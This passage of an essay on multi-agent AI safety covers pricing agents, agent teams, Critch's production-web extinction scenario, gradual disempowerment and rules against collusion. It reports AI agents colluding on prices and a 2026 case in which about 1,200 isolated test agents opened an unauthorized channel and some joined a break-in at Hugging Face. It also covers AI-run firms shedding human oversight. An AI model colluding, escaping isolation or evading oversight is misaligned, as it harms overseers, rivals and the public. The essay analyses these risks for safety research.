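| Agents choosing letters: share using each letter | Agreement, but not the letter | Agents committed to another letter | Enough of them overturned the agreement |
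| Sellers that see rivals' prices: price | Only a range, from near cost to the monopoly price | A rival program that kept undercutting | Prices fell in the one reported run |
| Sellers that see only their own results: price | A price near cost | None after prices settled | Prices fell from high starting points |
| Traders in a double auction: price and number of trades | $2 and six trades | None | Most markets showed no steady approach |

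The sellers that see only their own results come closest to passing the test, because theory predicts their target price and they reached it from higher prices in repeated runs. Agents choosing letters also do well if the target is agreement on any letter. A particular letter is a much less reliable target, since Llama 3.1 agents switched letters spontaneously.

Sellers that see their rivals' prices are harder to judge. Fish and colleagues' agents tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, which suggests that prices recover from small shocks. But under repeated-game theory, almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels can last, so one could not have calculated a particular high price in advance. Bichler and colleagues call some of their price patterns attractors, but also say that researchers still need to study how they respond to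 perturbations.

Such a study would be simple to run. Once prices had settled, the experimenter could force one seller to charge a different price for ten periods, then let it set its own price again. If prices returned to their old level whether the forced price was higher or lower, that level would be a target in Flint's sense. If they settled at a different level, the old one would only be where the sellers happened to have stopped.

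The prices that the pricing agents converge on are also easy to change. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history lowers prices considerably. Doing both, and having agents choose probabilities and update them less often, brings prices close to the competitive level without anyone telling the agents which price to reach. But mixing the two kinds of seller can bring high prices back, so a change that works on one population may not work on another.

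### Teams with a lead

Companies often avoid the question of where the agents' target comes from by writing the target down. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents, which ran on an early version of Fable 5.2, received a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, the necessary definitions and 47 results that an earlier team had proved.

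One agent, the lead, had instructions to split up the work and assign it to the other 999. The helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and ask about anything unclear. All of them could claim tasks and leave notes in a shared database, and a grader checked each finished proof.

This team resembles Flint's building crew. Its target was written down before the work began, and the grader could recognize a correct proof whoever wrote it. Changing the list would give the same team a different theorem to prove. A market has no such list, and nobody can set its prices by editing one document.

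The lead's contribution is less clear. When Anthropic asked teams to build a fantasy game, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad either way. One possible reason is that the theorem team could check every piece of its work against a definite standard, whereas the game teams had no program that could test whether their game was fun. Keeping track of progress also matters. Martin reports that the first attempts in Anthropic's earlier work on Fermat's theorem failed because agents lost track of the project's state. A platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs solved the problem.

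An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one team the same list, database and grader but no lead, and removing another team's lead halfway through. If both teams still finished the proof, the written goal and the record of progress would be enough to keep a team on course.

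## What this means for making multi-agent AI safe

The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for one company from a single list. Agents that work for rival companies have no such shared list, and the economy they make up could produce outcomes that no company chose. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) argued that such an economy could even drive humanity to extinction, and that making each AI system loyal to its owner might not be enough to prevent this.

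### The production web

A robust agent-agnostic process tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Different people may lead at different times, which makes it agent-agnostic. It can also be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one member.

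Every walker knows the group is going to the restaurant, so that target is easy to explain. In Critch's main story, the production web, nobody intends the ending. Companies buy software that automates management. Those that use it make decisions and deals faster, and the others have to follow or fall behind. Automated mines, builders, utilities and factories trade more and more with one another, until together they can run without anyone else. They sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that they do any harm. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

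In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. The ending is the same because automating either job makes a company faster, and its rivals then need to automate both to keep up. In a third version, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or lose importance.

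Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps production speeding up no matter which company automates first. Shutting down or realigning one company's AI would then not stop the process, because the other companies would continue it. He therefore recommends reducing the pressure as well as giving each agent a strong preference against displacing humans.

The three versions illustrate the idea but can't test it, because Critch wrote all the endings. In a review under the essay, one reader objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. The lasting differences in efficiency between real firms support the first point. But a company that runs mostly on software could copy itself much more exactly than those firms can, so selection among such companies might be stronger than anything economists have observed.

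### Where the resources would go

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection in the comments. Suppose each company's AI really serves its shareholders. It will automate, trade and invest as fast as any rival, but the shareholders can still decide how to spend the proceeds, and they need food and air. If oxygen were running out, their AI would work as hard to secure it as other machines work to secure electricity. Christiano asked where an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that the AI systems are misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy also attributed the failures in the story to ordinary misalignment.

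Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them, even if it warns that it will then serve the directors less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch saw this as a bargaining failure, and thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how AI-run companies could reach such agreements than by working on the alignment of single systems.

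Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. So the two were partly using different names for the same failure. They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to keep serving people.

Suppose two companies start at the same size. One grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on people and grows by 9 per cent. After 50 years, the second company is 74 times its original size and still has 39 per cent of their combined wealth. If waiting for human approval cuts its growth to 5 per cent, its share falls to 9 per cent. Christiano expected the disadvantage to be very small. Critch agreed about the long run but expected a serious disadvantage early on, while companies are racing to automate. Neither had measurements to settle the disagreement.

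Another commenter doubted that governments would do nothing. A few powers control most of the world's wealth and AI industry, and they already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them of the danger, they would have the motive and the means to agree on a slowdown. This seems a strong reply to the third version of the story, in which countries compete to relax their rules. But it depends on the advisers being honest, which makes aligning individual systems more important, as Christiano and Kosoy had argued.

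### Institutions that need people

People could also lose control without any production web. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. A government that ruins its citizens loses taxes and soldiers. Companies need customers with money, which most customers earn by working. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living believers to spread it.

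This dependence is negative feedback that nobody designed, and AI could remove it. If machines do most of the work and staff the army, and taxes on AI profits pay for the government, the government can neglect its citizens without becoming weaker. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Oil states still need people to serve as police and soldiers, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but may understate its size. Deliberate pressure would also weaken, since a strike has little force if machines can replace the strikers.

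Attempts to fix one institution may put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can still buy what they need, but only as long as the state keeps paying them, and the state no longer depends on them for taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, and omits conflict and organized resistance. People act on what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If depositors expect a sound bank to fail and withdraw their money, it does fail. In the same way, the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval long before the technology itself could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

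The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest and regulation, but argue that both lose force as institutions come to need people less. The dispute is therefore largely about timing. People have the most leverage while institutions still need their work, but this is also when they have the least evidence of harm. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect an early reaction, but that reaction might not be well aimed or last.

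Other critics argue, much as Christiano does, that shareholders and directors want to keep their power and will vote accordingly, so some humans will remain in charge if AI systems do as their owners say. Kulveit and colleagues mention a possible counterexample, the English landowners who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. Even if the critics are right, their argument is less reassuring for people who live on wages than for people who own shares.

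### Changing the agents

Proposals for preventing these outcomes would change the agents, the rules between them or the conditions around them. Most work on AI safety so far has tried to change the agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain why this may not be enough by dividing failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together.
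- Conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion, in which agents cooperate where they should compete, as when sellers fix prices.

Loyalty to a user doesn't prevent conflict or collusion. If two users want the same plot of land, their loyal agents may fight over it, and two pricing agents may both earn more for their users by colluding. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Letting agents talk helps them avoid miscoordination, but it also helped Anthropic's simulated sellers agree on minimum prices.

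The choice of agent can still make a big difference. For example, it greatly affected whether Anthropic's agents with conflicting instructions reached a truce. But a company won't necessarily choose the better-behaved agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so that it loses customers to less careful agents. The paper suggests safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. This should work when an unsafe agent would harm its own buyer, but few buyers will pay much to protect strangers.

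### Changing the rules between agents

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written instruction with an enforced rule. Pairs of language models ran firms that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. Firms in such markets can collude without fixing prices if each leaves some of the goods to the other.

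Two firms can earn more by dividing markets between them than by competing in each one. Suppose both can make two goods at no cost, and each good sells for 90 minus the total number of that good produced. If they compete in both goods, each firm makes 30 of each, both prices are 30, and each firm earns 1,800 per round. If they instead take one good each and make 45 of it, both prices rise to 45 and each firm earns 2,025.

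The experiment ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, nothing discouraged collusion. In the second, the agents' instructions included a written ban. In the third, a public document listed the sanctions for collusion, one program checked the market for signs of it, and another applied the sanctions. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs with no rule and in 5.6 per cent with the enforced rule. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

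In the small example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 225 per round, and a ban without penalties doesn't change that. Dividing the market would become unprofitable only if each firm's expected fine exceeded 225 per round. Similarly, the toll on Braess's link had no effect below a certain threshold.

The experiment doesn't show that changing agents is useless, because an instruction is a much weaker change than retraining a model. Agents in the third condition could also read about the rules, so some of the effect may have come from the information rather than the sanctions. Announcing the sanctions without applying them would separate the two. Outside the laboratory, firms would have a reason to look for kinds of collusion that the checking program can't detect.

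Other proposals would charge agents for the harm they cause. Agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text make it less accurate and more expensive for everyone else to search. Tomašev and colleagues would charge a high fee for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low one for something new. Whoever sets the fee needs to know how much harm each action does, as with the best toll in Braess's network. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful, so each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating what information is worth.

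*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for computing time, data and tools. The aim is for no user to prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own, though the paper acknowledges that more capable agents may still bid better.

Another advantage of this proposal is that, if each budget is fixed before bidding starts, the auction resembles a Fisher market, in which economists can prove that prices converge for many kinds of tastes. However, the researchers also imagine agents paying one another for favours, such as giving up a hotel booking. Agents' incomes would then depend on prices, as the incomes of Scarf's traders do, and the proof would no longer apply.

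*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes a similar case for AI agents that help run buildings. It argues that designers should write "rules of encounter" under which self-interested agents produce results that people can accept, instead of only trying to make each agent perform well.

Agents may follow rules other than the written ones. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another while it tested their hacking skills. The agents found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

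Rules that work for people may also fail for agents. In Törbel, a villager who paid a fine would still live there the next summer and have a reputation to protect. An agent's owner can delete it and start a copy under another name. Törnberg therefore wants the people or organizations that operate the agents to be accountable. *Distributional AGI Safety* similarly suggests giving each agent a permanent identity tied to its legal owner and requiring it to put down a deposit before it takes on risky work.

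Törnberg proposes testing which rules work by giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. For instance, research agents in one population might have to review other papers before publishing their own, while those in another could review voluntarily. Compulsory reviewing might produce more scrutiny, or just careless reviews and exchanges of favours. Törnberg has some stake in the answer because he runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that makes reviewing compulsory. Such experiments can show whether agents keep to the goals people set for them, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

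### Changing the conditions around them

Some proposals would limit how far agents' activity can affect everyone else. In 2010, automated trading contributed to the flash crash, a sudden fall in US share prices. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that a crash among AI agents could similarly spread to ordinary markets if the two are freely connected. The aim is to connect them only at a few monitored points, rather than not at all, because agents have to affect the outside world to be useful. *Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes automatic circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity suddenly rises, and human approval for important actions. However, agents might produce more requests than people can check.

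Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single company or government controls how open this boundary is. That depends on everyone who connects an agent to a bank account or a shop. Each company gains by connecting its own agents, even if all companies would be safer with fewer connections. Insulation therefore requires the kind of agreement that the boards in Critch's story fail to reach.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems can own. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. If only some countries adopt it, the countries whose people have the least control could end up with the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking measures such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major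 corporate decisions that AI systems make. Tracking these wouldn't stop the gradual disempowerment of people, but it would give them evidence of it while they still had leverage. The paper says nobody yet has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it.

### Moving a target and predicting one

Markets and traffic support the main idea behind the rule-based proposals, that a rule can change where a system ends up even when no agent is aiming for that result. A toll shifted the traffic in Braess's network, and Goeree and Lindsay's schedules stopped prices from circling in Scarf's economy. But in both cases somebody knew the roads or the traders' tastes and could calculate the result in advance. Nobody has that information about a whole economy of AI agents, so a well-meant rule could make everyone worse off, as the new road did for Braess's drivers.

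These cases don't imply that an AI economy will converge on anything, since prices kept cycling in Scarf's economy and among three competing AI sellers. The production web scenario depends on something close to convergence, because automation has to run to completion despite any disturbance. Researchers could test this on a small scale by simulating an economy of firms, automating different jobs first in different runs, and removing the leading firm halfway through. If people always ended up making about the same share of the decisions, the process would be robust in Critch's sense, at least in the simulated economy.

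Gradual disempowerment can happen without institutions converging on a particular state. If institutions no longer needed people, they could drift away from human interests in any direction, as a ball may roll in any direction once the valley holding it in place flattens out. This drift could be just as dangerous as convergence.

The cases also don't show that competition leads to harm. Competition brought prices close to cost when AI sellers couldn't see what their rivals charged. Critch writes that some robust agent-agnostic processes are good, and gives the example of companies competing to provide better regulation. He wants the boards of rival companies to all promise to hold back. Such an agreement has much the same form as a price-fixing deal, and in the comments he named antitrust law as one obstacle to it. A regulator would have to allow AI companies to agree on how carefully to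 automate while preventing them from agreeing on what to charge.
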